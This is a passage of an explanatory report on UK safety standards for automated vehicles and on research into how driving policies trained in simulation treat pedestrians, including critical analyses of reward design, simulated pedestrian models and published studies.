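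The transport secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety on the statement, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. Ministers must have "particular regard" to it when they authorise a vehicle, and must check the whole fleet against it every year. The statement therefore guides a minister's judgement and does not set rules for when a car should brake.

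The benchmark was one of three that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft statement, lists the other two as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and the average human driver. The first would not have covered much of what pedestrians complain about, because a driver who never stops for people waiting at a crosswalk may go years without causing an accident.

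### Six workshops

Earlier British surveys and consultations were mostly about broader questions. Cass, Brown and colleagues, for example, held eight workshops in 2024 on privately owned and shared vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) is about driving behaviour. It describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately, questioned an expert and discussed road scenarios.

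Participants described good driving mainly in terms of behaviour rather than casualty figures. Non-drivers said a careful human driver brakes in plenty of time, keeps away from the pavement and does not intimidate pedestrians. Urban drivers wanted drivers to be polite, but not so polite that they confuse others, much as the car did when it stopped beside the family who had waved it on. Some of the participants' requests for automated vehicles conflicted.

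| Question | Some participants | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May the car bend a rule? | Rural drivers: cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre requires it | Rural non-drivers: follow the Highway Code very closely, and break the law only to avoid an accident |
| How cautious should it be? | Rural drivers: not so cautious that it frustrates others | Semi-urban non-drivers: slower than human drivers |

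The lists record what people in each group mentioned, not how many agreed. But the rural drivers would probably be happier than the rural non-drivers with a Waymo that crosses a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck.

More participants accepted the legal benchmark after the workshops. Beforehand, 38% thought "careful and competent" a reasonable standard for automated vehicles, 45% were unsure and 17% disagreed. Afterwards, 73% thought it reasonable, 17% were unsure and 11% disagreed. Most of the shift was among people who had been unsure. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to people and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

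Many participants had taken "careful and competent" to mean average, and accepted the standard only after seeing a graph that placed it well above the average driver. The researchers recommended criteria making clear that only the very best drivers meet the standard. The government's draft does not do this. In it, the government argues that careful and competent drivers are better than average because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Under the draft, data from human drivers should represent those who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Many ordinary drivers fit that description, so some participants may have endorsed a higher standard than the one the government proposes.

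Fewer participants changed their minds in response to casualty statistics. Most who thought well of human drivers considered the numbers low for the amount of driving people do, while most who thought badly of them considered the numbers high. A few rural non-drivers who had thought most drivers were careful and competent decided they were not.

When participants considered a road incident, they rarely accepted an excuse and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. This is a much stricter test than Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica collision, in which the company took the car's approach speed as given.

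### Who answered the consultation

Before drafting the principles, the government invited evidence in the summer of 2025. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations. Safety and road-user groups sent 11, insurers nine, and vehicle developers and manufacturers seven. No response came from an organisation listed as a disability group.

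Other respondents raised concerns on behalf of disabled people. Several doubted whether the vehicles would recognise wheelchair users, people with mobility aids or guide dogs, and people who move in unusual ways. Some worried that sensors would miss children because of their height, or that older people would struggle to tell what a vehicle was doing. One argued that disabled people should help design services from the start.

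RoSPA, the accident-prevention charity, called the Highway Code a sensible starting point but warned that comparing automated vehicles with human drivers on average could hide important differences. Of the 59 respondents who answered a question on fairness, 85% wanted a fairness principle. Opponents argued that emerging international rules already covered fairness or that it had nothing to do with road safety.

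PACTS (2024), a British road-safety group, described government plans for a fairness principle that would aim to keep automated vehicles from adversely affecting vulnerable road users. The draft that the government published on 17 June 2026 has no separate fairness principle. Instead, it states that vehicles should improve safety for all and avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. It also states that overall safety should not improve at any group's expense, but the word "disproportionate" could still allow a small increase in risk that somebody judges proportionate.

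Three of the other nine principles directly concern encounters with pedestrians. Vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably, and interact safely with all road users, which includes "being considerate around pedestrians". Some urban drivers in the workshops had asked for "considerate" as a third word in the standard.

The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent, but the government proposes an equivalent one because nobody has defined a higher one in measurable terms and it wants to match planned United Nations rules and avoid delaying the vehicles. Some respondents called this unambitious for machines that never get tired. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The wording could still change before the final statement goes to Parliament for approval, which BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects in 2027.

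### Why there is no number

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government rejected this for now because early fleets will be too small to produce enough data. A rough calculation supports this reasoning. If careful drivers injure one pedestrian every 10 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without injuring a pedestrian before we could be 95% confident that it was no worse. A hundred cars each covering 30,000 miles a year would take ten years to drive that far.

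This argument does not apply to everyday conduct. With data from roughly 400 encounters, a regulator could estimate how often cars stop for people waiting at zebra crossings, to within about 5 percentage points. The same hundred cars might have that many encounters in a few days. Respondents to the call for evidence suggested measuring other frequent events, including near misses, harsh braking and breaches of traffic rules. These figures would include a family jumping back onto the pavement, if the company or the family reported it.

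### From an opinion to a braking profile

Survey respondents mostly judge automated vehicles they have never encountered. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that people may not do what they say they would, and some workshop participants predicted that they would ask for less proof once they were used to the vehicles. One British study tried to reduce this problem by taking vehicles to Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton for a week each and interviewing residents. It also included a comparison area without automated vehicles. More than 1,000 people took part, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Seeing the vehicles for a week is a better basis for judgement than reading a short description, but the study asked what people thought of the technology and wanted from it, which is a broader question than how a particular car should treat them at a kerb.

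Ordinary survey samples also include few of the people who depend most on how the car behaves. Only about 4% of Guerra and colleagues' respondents were 75 or older, roughly half the share in the census. The published breakdown of respondents does not cover disability. If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a survey of 1,000 will include about ten wheelchair users. If five of them object to a manoeuvre, the true share of wheelchair users who object could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths, and the five objections would barely change the survey's overall average.

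Even when everyone supports a request, the engineer may still have to decide most of how the car should carry it out. Suppose everyone agrees that a car travelling at 30 km/h should be considerate to a woman at the kerb 40 metres ahead. At least three ways of stopping could count as considerate.

| Where braking starts | Braking rate | Where the car stops | Time until it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
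| 40 m from her | 1.2 m/s² | 10 m short | 7.2 s |
| 40 m from her | 0.9 m/s² | 2.5 m short | 9.0 s |
| 16 m from her | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m short | 6.2 s |

The second way of braking is the gentlest for passengers. The third stops the car soonest, but for almost three seconds the woman sees a car that is not slowing. The experiments on braking support the first, in which the car slows early and stops well back. The word "considerate" does not specify which way the car should brake, or whether it should stop at all when the driver has priority.

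The engineer also has to decide how much time to allow for crossing. The man with the walking stick needs 4.4 seconds to cross a lane that the woman crosses in 2.7. A car could try to recognise that he walks slowly, though several respondents doubted that it could. Or it could allow everyone 4.4 seconds, which protects him even if the software fails to notice the stick, but delays passengers by up to 1.7 seconds when the pedestrian is faster. Participants in the surveys and workshops were not asked to weigh that protection against the delay.

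British officials are trying to fill part of this gap with expert judgement. The driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess vehicles for commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter examiner training. An examiner could mark down the late, hard stop without a formula for considerate driving. But examiners normally judge a drive from inside the car, and the woman at the kerb might judge it differently.

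## Driving policies trained in simulation to take pedestrians into account

Engineers can let a car try many braking profiles on simulated pedestrians and keep whichever scores best, rather than choosing one by hand. But they still have to write the reward and decide how the simulated pedestrians respond, and both choices affect what the car learns.

Luca Crosato, then a doctoral student at Northumbria University, used this method to train cars that give weight to a pedestrian's progress as well as their own. *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO* (Crosato, Wei and colleagues, 2021) combined social value orientation with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network serves as the driving policy. A year later, *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* introduced a more realistic simulated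 pedestrian and a revised reward. Crosato's 2023 thesis, *Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, applied the idea to a busy junction. This is early work, and other researchers have since built better simulated pedestrians and tested other kinds of software with people.

### One car and one pedestrian

In the 2022 version, a car drives along a straight road, 60 metres long and 6 metres wide, while one pedestrian tries to cross. The state consists of five numbers: the car's speed, two for the pedestrian's position relative to the car and two for the pedestrian's velocity. The software therefore has no information about a wave, a glance or a walking stick. The only action is to set the car's acceleration, between −2.9 and +2.9 m/s², so the car cannot steer around the pedestrian.

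The reward has one part for the car and one for the pedestrian, weighted by the angle φ as in the usual formula. The car's part subtracts 100 for a collision, adds 40 for reaching the end of the road and includes a −4 term to encourage the car to finish quickly. The pedestrian's part is positive while the pedestrian is crossing in front of the car and grows with walking speed. It shrinks towards zero as the car gets closer, because stopping right beside someone could be dangerous or feel unsafe.

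This captures only some of what a pedestrian might care about. Walking speed summed over time is distance, so apart from the allowance for closeness, a relaxed crossing scores about the same as a frightened run. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb adds nothing to the score, however long they have waited.

The collision penalty is also in the car's part of the reward, so it shrinks as the angle rises. At 80° the penalty is 17 points instead of 100. This did no visible harm in the tests, but it is odd that the most considerate setting penalizes collisions the least.

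We also cannot compare the car's angle with a person's, because the developer chooses how many points a pedestrian's progress earns. Doubling that number would make a car trained at 30° behave like one previously trained at 49°. A car set to 30° is therefore not necessarily as considerate as the average person in the money-sharing task, who also scored about 30°.

The simulated pedestrian decides when to cross by calculating the spare time. This is the time to arrival, minus the time needed to cross the lane and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds. The spare time and the car's acceleration determine a number between 0 and 1, called motivation:

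motivation = 1 / (1 + e^−(3 × spare time − 0.3 × acceleration − 2.2))

The model smooths this number over successive time steps, and the pedestrian heads for the far kerb when the smoothed value exceeds 0.3. Simulated forces also push the pedestrian away from the front of a fast car or around a slow one.

A car can exploit this rule by accelerating. Suppose it is 20 metres away at 30 km/h, so it will arrive in 2.4 seconds. The simulated pedestrian walks at 2 m/s and needs 1.75 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane, which leaves 0.6 seconds to spare. If the car holds its speed, the pedestrian's motivation settles at 0.40 and the pedestrian sets off. If the car accelerates at 2.9 m/s², then even before it has gained much speed the formula gives a motivation of 0.22, which is too low for the pedestrian to go. Cars trained at 0° did learn to accelerate to stop the pedestrian from crossing.

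The walking speed matters too. According to Crosato's thesis, 2 m/s is about 1.5 times pedestrians' average crossing speed. The man with the walking stick, who walks at 0.8 m/s, would be unlike any pedestrian in the car's training.

### Learning to yield

At the start of training, the car acts more or less at random. The researchers compared two algorithms for improving its driving. Soft actor-critic trains one network to estimate the future reward from each action and another to choose actions with high estimates. It also rewards variety, so the car keeps experimenting. Proximal policy optimisation limits how much the policy can change at each update, which makes training more stable. The researchers used each algorithm to train five cars, with angles from 0° to 80°, for about 150 minutes per car.

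At first, every car learned to drive aggressively, even with an angle close to 90°. The simulated pedestrian tended to wait, so the car rarely received the points it could earn by braking and letting the pedestrian cross. The researchers solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training.

How readily the car yielded depended on the pedestrians it encountered as well as on its reward. The same could be true of software that learns from real encounters if most people, like Fowler at his crosswalk, wait for the car to slow first.

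### What changed with the angle

In the 2021 study, Crosato and colleagues trained nine cars at angles from 0° to 80° and tested each in 100 encounters. None hit the pedestrian. Cars with higher angles generally took longer to reach their goal and kept farther from the pedestrian, but their behaviour changed clearly only at about 30° and above. Below that, the cars took the lane before the pedestrian could start crossing. At high angles, they slowed near pedestrians even when no one was crossing.

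The car at 50° was the most hesitant. It wavered between speeding up and slowing down, the pedestrian hesitated too, and they reached an impasse. This resembles the halting that Brown and colleagues saw in videos of real cars, but here the software knew exactly where the pedestrian was, so better sensors would not have solved the problem. The result also means that developers cannot assume that giving slightly more weight to the pedestrian will always improve the encounter for the pedestrian.

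In the 2022 study, cars trained at 80° slowed early to let the pedestrian start. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and it is close to what helped people most in the braking experiments. The choice of algorithm also affected how the cars drove. According to Crosato, cars trained with soft actor-critic stopped 30% earlier and kept 1.5 metres farther from pedestrians than cars trained with the other algorithm, which accelerated 20% more smoothly. Although both had the same reward, a pedestrian might prefer the car that stops earlier and a passenger the smoother one.

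None of these cars hit anyone either, in 1,000 encounters with the usual pedestrian or 1,000 with one who crossed regardless of the car. Even the car at 0° had learned to brake for pedestrians who ignored it, though it intimidated those who would give way. This is safe, but it rewards pedestrians for crossing recklessly.

With no collisions in 1,000 encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The result also depends on where and how fast the simulated pedestrians crossed. Cars started at up to 15 m/s, and at that speed, with braking limited to 2.9 m/s², a car would have needed 38 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead of it, avoiding a collision would have depended partly on the pedestrian moving out of the way.

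### A busier junction

Crosato's thesis added other cars at a junction without signals. The learned car could brake, accelerate or hold its speed. The pedestrian also learned, and Crosato trained the two in rounds. The first car trained against a pedestrian that followed a simple rule, crossing if cars on the main road were more than 4 seconds away on both sides. The first learned pedestrian trained against a simple car. Crosato then trained new versions of each against the ones already trained.

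This reward gave the car points for other people's progress, so the car could have earned points indefinitely by standing still and letting everyone pass. Crosato therefore added a penalty for failing to move within 40 seconds. The table gives results for some of the angles, first on the two manoeuvres used in training and then on a new one. Collisions include those with other cars.

| Angle | Collisions, familiar manoeuvres | Collisions, new manoeuvre | Timeouts, new manoeuvre | Average duration |
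| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 15% | 21% | 2% | 9.1 s |
| 10° | 20% | 22% | 3% | 5.7 s |
| 30° | 11% | 16% | 5% | 13.7 s |
| 50° | 9% | 12% | 2% | 15.3 s |
| 70° | 13% | 17% | 11% | 20.0 s |
| 80° | 12% | 18% | 28% | 30.0 s |

The car did best here at 50°, the angle that had produced the impasse in the simpler setting, so the best angle does not carry over from one reward and street to another. At 80° the freezing robot problem returned despite the penalty, and the car timed out in more than a quarter of the new episodes. Its waiting did help other vehicles, as Crosato found that the social term could increase the rate at which they crossed the junction by roughly 30%.

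The ranking of the angles is less certain than it appears in the table, because Crosato trained only one final car per angle and reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from one run to the next. Separating the effect of the angle from luck would require training several cars per angle. None of the cars was safe enough to use. Even the best collided in 12% of the new episodes, and Crosato concluded that a separate safety system would have to oversee the learned policy.

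### People in virtual reality, but with human drivers

The thesis also includes an experiment for which Crosato recruited 16 pairs of people. One person in each pair drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, while the other wore a headset and a motion-capture suit and decided whether to cross in front of it. None of the cars were driven by the learned policies. The pairs produced 775 encounters, of which 480 were usable, and the pedestrian crossed in 242.

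Crosato used the recordings to train a network that predicts where the car and pedestrian will go over the next 2.4 seconds. Its predictions of the pedestrian's position were off by 17 centimetres on average. The network could help a car anticipate people, but its accuracy does not show whether pedestrians would find a car at 30° rude or one at 80° confusing. Crosato planned to test the driving policies in the same virtual environment.

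### How a car could learn to creep

A car trained in simulation can also learn to push people back without anyone intending it. Suppose a car has stopped 5 metres short of a woman who is about to cross. Its reward subtracts 1 point for each second of waiting and 1,000 for a collision, but nothing for discomfort. If the car stays still, she takes 1 second to set off and 2.7 seconds to clear the lane, so the car loses 3.7 points.

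The car could instead creep forward at 0.5 m/s. Suppose 60% of simulated pedestrians step back within a second, so the car drives on and loses only 1 point. The other 40% hesitate for that second and then cross as before, so the car stops again and loses 4.7 points in total.

| What the car does | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Stays still | 3.7 |
| Creeps forward | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4.7 = 2.5 |

Creeping forward improves the car's score, and would do so even if only 28% of pedestrians stepped back. A collision penalty of any size would hardly matter, because a car moving at 0.5 m/s can stop within about 5 centimetres. The algorithm would probably learn to creep without being programmed to, because the car sometimes rolls forward at random during training, scores better when it does, and so becomes more likely to do it again.

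Camara and Fox proposed that cars deliberately enter people's personal space to deter them. The car here would do much the same without anyone having weighed the ethics. This might well deter real pedestrians, since the Stanford car put off two on the day it moved in a similar way.

One remedy is to subtract points whenever someone steps back. In this example, a penalty of more than 2.7 points would stop creeping from raising the car's score, however many people gave way. But the penalty would not apply if a pedestrian felt threatened and stood her ground. The 2.7 figure is also based on the car's delay rather than the pedestrian's discomfort, so there is no reason to think it is the right penalty for making someone step back. Developers would have to ask pedestrians how uncomfortable they felt, and researchers have begun to build rewards from pedestrians' ratings.

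Crosato's reward offers partial protection, because a car with a high enough angle loses points if it prevents a crossing. But the reward treats a pedestrian whom the car has pushed back the same as one who never tried to cross.

### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning partly avoids this problem because it needs no penalty for waiting. A policy trained by behavioural cloning, the simplest method, will creep only if the recorded drivers did.

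An algorithm that imitates human drivers will also copy their failures to yield, like those Lee and colleagues recorded at the Munich zebra crossing. It cannot determine whether a driver kept going because of distraction or impatience, or because the pedestrian gave a wave that the sensors missed.

A network trained to imitate human drivers can behave worse than any of them. Suppose that, 20 metres from a pedestrian, half the drivers brake at 2.5 m/s² and half hold their speed at 30 km/h. A network trained to minimise the mean squared error against the recorded braking will brake at the average, 1.25 m/s². At that rate, the car would reach the pedestrian's path at 16 km/h, having slowed enough to look as if it were yielding. Engineers can avoid this by having the network produce one response or the other, but the car would then yield only half the time.

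Developers could also train only on drivers who yielded when they should have. Someone would then have to decide which driving is good, and avoiding that decision was part of the appeal of imitation. *Interaction-aware Decision-making* argues instead for reinforcement learning, which can outperform human drivers because it does not depend on copying them. This independence is an advantage only if the reward measures the right things.

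### Training the car and pedestrians together

Pedestrians can also learn alongside the car instead of being entirely scripted. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained one car together with 12 pedestrians on a simulated map with two junctions. The pedestrians followed computed routes and learned only when to go and when to wait. Each had a fixed tendency to jaywalk, which the car could not observe. The most reckless pedestrians jaywalked a quarter of the times they decided to go, while the most cautious never did.

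When the car was within 3 metres of a pedestrian, its speed averaged 5.43 m/s near people using a crosswalk and 8.08 m/s near jaywalkers, close to its top speed of 8.33 m/s. The researchers conclude that the car had not anticipated the jaywalkers. Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but accounted for 62% of collisions.

The hidden tendency probably explains only part of this difference in speed. Crosswalks stay in the same place, so the car could learn to slow there regardless of who was crossing, and it may also have been slowing for a turn. The car can also detect jaywalkers once they are on the road. On average, it began braking 3.4 seconds after a jaywalker stepped out, long enough for the woman in the first example to cross the lane. Some of those jaywalkers may have been too far away to need an earlier response, but the car may also have been slow to react.

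Another result makes the role of jaywalking less clear. With no jaywalking, the car still collided in 15% of episodes, compared with 16% at the usual level. If jaywalking caused 62% of collisions, removing it should have helped much more. Each episode ends at the first collision, so a car that no longer hits a jaywalker has more time to hit someone else, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. The collision rate rose substantially, to 28%, only when half of crossings were jaywalking.

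Aryan and colleagues report that training cars and pedestrians together reduced collisions by 30%. They also swapped the cars and pedestrians, which helps show where the improvement came from.

| Collision rate | Pedestrians who always go | Pedestrians trained with the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car trained alone | 20% | 16% |
| Car trained with pedestrians | 16% | 14% |

Training the car with pedestrians reduced its collision rate from 20% to 14%. Among pedestrians who never waited, the rate fell only to 16%. The rest of the improvement came from pedestrians who had learned to wait for a fast car. The researchers call this cooperation emergent, but they had given pedestrians a small bonus for it. A developer who looked only at the overall fall could wrongly attribute all of it to more cautious driving.

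The researchers gave the car no points for stopping, to keep it from yielding forever. They do not claim that real pedestrians learn this way, or that a 14% collision rate is safe. They present the method as a way to generate difficult encounters for testing, and it seems better suited to that than to producing a finished driving policy. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) also trained both the pedestrian and the driver by reinforcement learning, but built in the limits of human perception and movement.

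### Planning with a model of the pedestrian

A car can also take the pedestrian's response into account without learning by trial and error. In model predictive control, the software calculates the best sequence of accelerations for a short period ahead, carries out the first and then recalculates. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving in Mixed Urban Traffic*, gave such a planner three aims: to accelerate gently, to stay near its preferred speed and to keep away from the pedestrian. It predicts the pedestrian's walking speed with a simple formula:

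predicted speed = normal speed / (1 + e^(c − spare time))

Spare time is how much sooner the pedestrian would reach the car's path than the car would reach the crossing point, and a higher c describes a more cautious person. With the car 40 metres away at 30 km/h, the woman would reach the middle of the lane about 3.5 seconds before it. The formula predicts that she would walk at 81% of her normal speed if c is 2, and at 37% if c is 4. If the car slowed to 20 km/h, the prediction for a c of 4 would rise to 86%. The planner can therefore predict that slowing would encourage her to cross.

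Pedestrians who are unsure usually either go or wait, rather than walk at 37% of their normal speed. Varga and colleagues also treat the fraction as the probability of crossing, which makes more sense, but the planner then plans for an average of the two outcomes, much like the cloned driving policy that half-brakes.

The researchers tested the planner with 25 people in a simulator that projected the scene around them and tracked their movements. Participants could do what they chose, and the car responded. The researchers compared the planner with a simpler controller that used rules about the pedestrian's intention, and with a cautious one that did not account for interaction.

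| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Time to complete the encounter | Generally shorter with the two intention-aware controllers than with the cautious one |
| Safety margins | Tighter with the intention-aware controllers |
| Participants' ratings (24 people) | Tended to favour the intention-aware controllers |
| Planner compared with rules | No significant difference on most measures; time to collision differed in one scenario |

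People tended to prefer the cars that left them less room, which suggests that a larger safety margin does not always make a car more acceptable. But they knew a simulated car could not hurt them, so they may have cared more about delay than they would on a street. The planner's extra calculation brought little measurable benefit over the rules, though with 25 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

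The experiment did not include a learned policy, so it cannot show whether planning works better than reinforcement learning. But unlike Crosato's and Aryan's studies, it tested the controller with people who could respond freely. Varga and colleagues also argue that learned policies are hard to verify, whereas engineers can inspect a planner's objectives and its model of the pedestrian. Inspection makes mistakes easier to find but does not rule them out. A planner that gives enough weight to keeping its speed could, like a learned policy, keep driving toward a pedestrian because its model predicts that this will make the pedestrian wait.

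### What a simulation score measures

When the same researchers design the reward, the pedestrians and the test, a good score shows that the car has learned to deal with those pedestrians, but it is much weaker evidence that the car can deal with real ones. A developer could even improve the score by changing the simulated pedestrians and not the car. In Aryan and colleagues' experiment, the collision rate of the car trained alone fell from 20% to 16% just because it met different pedestrians. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* similarly reports fewer collisions with its pedestrian than with the default one in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, under the same conditions.

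Crosato and colleagues compared their 2022 simulated pedestrian with human data. Its willingness to accept different gaps in traffic matched results from two earlier experiments, one of them restricted to people aged 20 to 30. This supports the model's account of when young adults start to cross, but does not show how they would respond to a car that suddenly accelerates to keep them on the kerb. Training makes this limitation more serious, because it reinforces whatever driving works on the simulated pedestrian, even if it works only because the pedestrian responds in ways no real person would.

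Some findings depend less on the details of the pedestrian model. A car that is rewarded more for a pedestrian's progress will probably yield more often with any reasonable model, but the 30° at which Crosato's cars began to do so could easily change. Poor scores are also more informative than good ones. If a car hits pedestrians in one out of eight episodes of its designers' own simulation, a street trial isn't needed to show that it is not ready.

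A stronger test would use simulated pedestrians that another team built and that the developers had never seen during training. Crosato's pedestrian who ignored the car and Aryan's swapped pedestrians come closer to such a test, but in each case the same team built both the pedestrians and the driving policy.

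## Simulated pedestrians built to cross as people do

Testing a driving policy on another team's simulated pedestrians is useful only if those pedestrians cross roads roughly as people do. The pedestrian supplied with CARLA, the most obvious candidate, does not. Several research groups have therefore tried to build more human-like pedestrians, and one group has used them to adjust how a car brakes.

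### The pedestrian in CARLA

CARLA's pedestrian is essentially a navigation program. As Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, a researcher gives it a destination and a maximum speed, and it follows a path and avoids things that come close. It does not predict where cars will be or model the decision to cross. CARLA's code reference lists a setting for the probability that pedestrians may cross roads on their routes, and a simple check for a nearby vehicle.

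*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* describes CARLA's pedestrian more favourably, as one that hesitates, abandons a crossing and crosses several lanes in one go. These behaviours could be by-products of obstacle avoidance, since a pedestrian who stops near a car looks hesitant.

In the experiments on braking, people crossed earlier when the car braked early. If a simulated pedestrian ignores this cue, the car cannot learn from that pedestrian how its driving affects people. Early braking then only delays the car, and training will tend to remove it.

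### Rational within human limits

Computational rationality is the theory that people choose whatever brings them the most reward, within the limits of their senses, minds and bodies. To apply it, researchers give a simulated pedestrian a reward and some human limits, train it by reinforcement learning, and then check whether it behaves like a person. Engineers could instead write a rule for each thing that pedestrians are known to do, but the number of rules would keep growing.

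In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on data from 20 people in virtual reality. Each person saw a car approach 14 times, at 25 or 50 km/h, and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The simulated pedestrian earned 20 points for crossing, lost 20 for a collision, and lost a tiny amount for delay.

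With perfect eyesight, the simulated pedestrian took every safe gap immediately. People do not, so the researchers also assumed noisy vision and a dislike of looming, the rapid growth of an approaching object in one's view. They represented this dislike by subtracting c/τ from the reward, where τ is the time to arrival and c is the strength of the dislike. If c is 20, crossing with the car 2 seconds away reduces the reward by 10 points, and crossing with it 5 seconds away reduces the reward by 4.

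The researchers looked for four known effects. People accept longer gaps more often, and accept a given time gap more often when the car is faster. When a car yields at close range, they cross earlier if it is slow or stops farther back.

| Simulated pedestrian | Effects reproduced | Average error in mean crossing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect vision, no dislike of looming | None | 2.90 s |
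| Dislike of looming only | Gap length and stopping distance; slow yielding cars in part | 0.94 s |
| Noisy vision only | Gap length and car speed; slow yielding cars in part | 1.30 s |
| Both | All four | 0.34 s |

Some of this success follows from the assumptions, since a pedestrian who loses points for crossing when the time to arrival is short will prefer longer gaps. The effect of car speed is more impressive, because nothing in the reward favours fast cars. Earlier researchers had treated it as a bias in human judgement, but here it emerged as the best response to poor eyesight.

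Wang and colleagues could not fully explain why their simulated pedestrian was more cautious around slow cars. Their best guess is that its estimates of arrival time vary more for slow cars, which makes caution worthwhile. This is counterintuitive, because at the same time to arrival a slow car is closer and its position is easier to judge. A model built from explicit assumptions can therefore still be hard to interpret after training.

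A simulated pedestrian's limits also have to match those of real people. *Intend-Wait-Perceive-Cross* (2023) describes a simulated pedestrian with a narrow field of view and limited working memory. These limits changed how long it waited and which gaps in traffic it took, but the researchers lacked the data to validate the model properly. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) added time pressure and the effort of walking to the Leeds model, which had covered the decision to cross but not walking speed.

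### The Aalto pedestrian

Those pedestrians mostly faced one car on a simple road. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, published in September 2026 by a team led from Aalto University in Finland, describes a simulated pedestrian that can cross several lanes of moving traffic in CARLA.

The simulated pedestrian perceives at most two approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away. It judges their distance from how far below the horizon they appear, so a small error in the angle matters much more for a distant car. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the road, the distance is 1.6 / tan(angle). An angle that is 0.01 radians (just over half a degree) too large makes a car at 40 metres seem 8 metres closer than it is, but a car at 10 metres seem only 60 centimetres closer.

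The pedestrian combines successive glances using a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating motion from noisy measurements. The filter uses its last estimate of the car's position, speed and acceleration to predict where the car should be now, then moves that estimate part of the way towards what the new glance shows. The more reliable the glance, the farther the estimate moves.

Every 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A change of action takes effect after an average delay of 0.35 seconds. If a car does something unexpected just after a decision, the pedestrian may therefore take about 0.65 seconds to respond. A car at 30 km/h travels 5.4 metres in that time.

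The reward balances safety against time and effort.

| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Reaching the other side | +40, plus up to 5 for progress on the way |
| Collision | −120 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Coming within 3 metres of a vehicle | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |

The penalty for closeness applies to any vehicle, presumably including one that has stopped. The simulated pedestrian would then lose 3 points for walking in front of a car that stops 2.5 metres short, so the scoring would favour crossing in front of cars that stop farther back.

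The researchers trained the simulated pedestrian with proximal policy optimisation on one CARLA map, among 35 to 45 vehicles that did not yield to pedestrians. They then checked for ten behaviours that earlier studies documented in people. For the behaviours that depend on traffic density, they reported odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of a behaviour rise from one density level to the next.

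| Documented behaviour | Result in simulation |
| --- | --- |
| Hesitating before stepping out | More common in denser traffic (odds ratio 11.7) |
| Accepting a gap after a longer wait | Occurred when the same gap was repeated |
| Accepting longer time gaps more often | Same direction as human data |
| Accepting a given time gap more often from faster cars | Same direction as human data |
| Crossing earlier when a yielding car is slow | Same direction as human data |
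| Crossing earlier when a yielding car stops farther back | Same direction as human data |
| Abandoning a crossing | More common in denser traffic (2.8) |
| Running or stepping back to avoid danger | Stepping back clearly more common in denser traffic (2.3), running barely (1.1) |
| Crossing lane by lane | More common in denser traffic (2.3) |
| Crossing all lanes in one go | Less common in denser traffic |

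The pedestrian behaved in the expected direction on all ten, although the trend for running was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The last two rows are the same result, since a pedestrian who crosses lane by lane is not crossing in one go.

The odds ratios probably overstate the effect of traffic. Traffic density was the number of vehicles that passed near the crosswalk during each episode. A pedestrian who hesitates makes the episode longer, so more vehicles pass and the episode counts as denser. Hesitation could therefore appear to increase with traffic even if traffic had no effect on it. Counting vehicles over a fixed period would avoid this.

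The evidence for impatience is also weak. The researchers repeatedly showed the simulated pedestrian a gap it had initially rejected, and found that the cumulative share of pedestrians who had accepted it rose over time. But a cumulative share can never fall, and it would rise even if the pedestrians' patience stayed the same. If a pedestrian had a steady 10% chance of accepting each gap, 19% would have accepted by the second gap and 27% by the third. Each episode also ended after 60 seconds, and the pedestrian could perceive the elapsed time, so it may have learned to take more risks before a deadline that real pedestrians do not face.

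The researchers compared the simulated pedestrian with the 20 people in the virtual-reality experiment on gap acceptance and yielding. The curves had similar shapes but the crossing times differed, partly because the simulated pedestrian started from a different place and the simulated cars did not hold their speeds exactly. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the simulated pedestrian's preferences between cars than for its timing. A developer deciding whether a car should start braking 30 or 35 metres away also needs realistic timing.

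### Collisions and new surroundings

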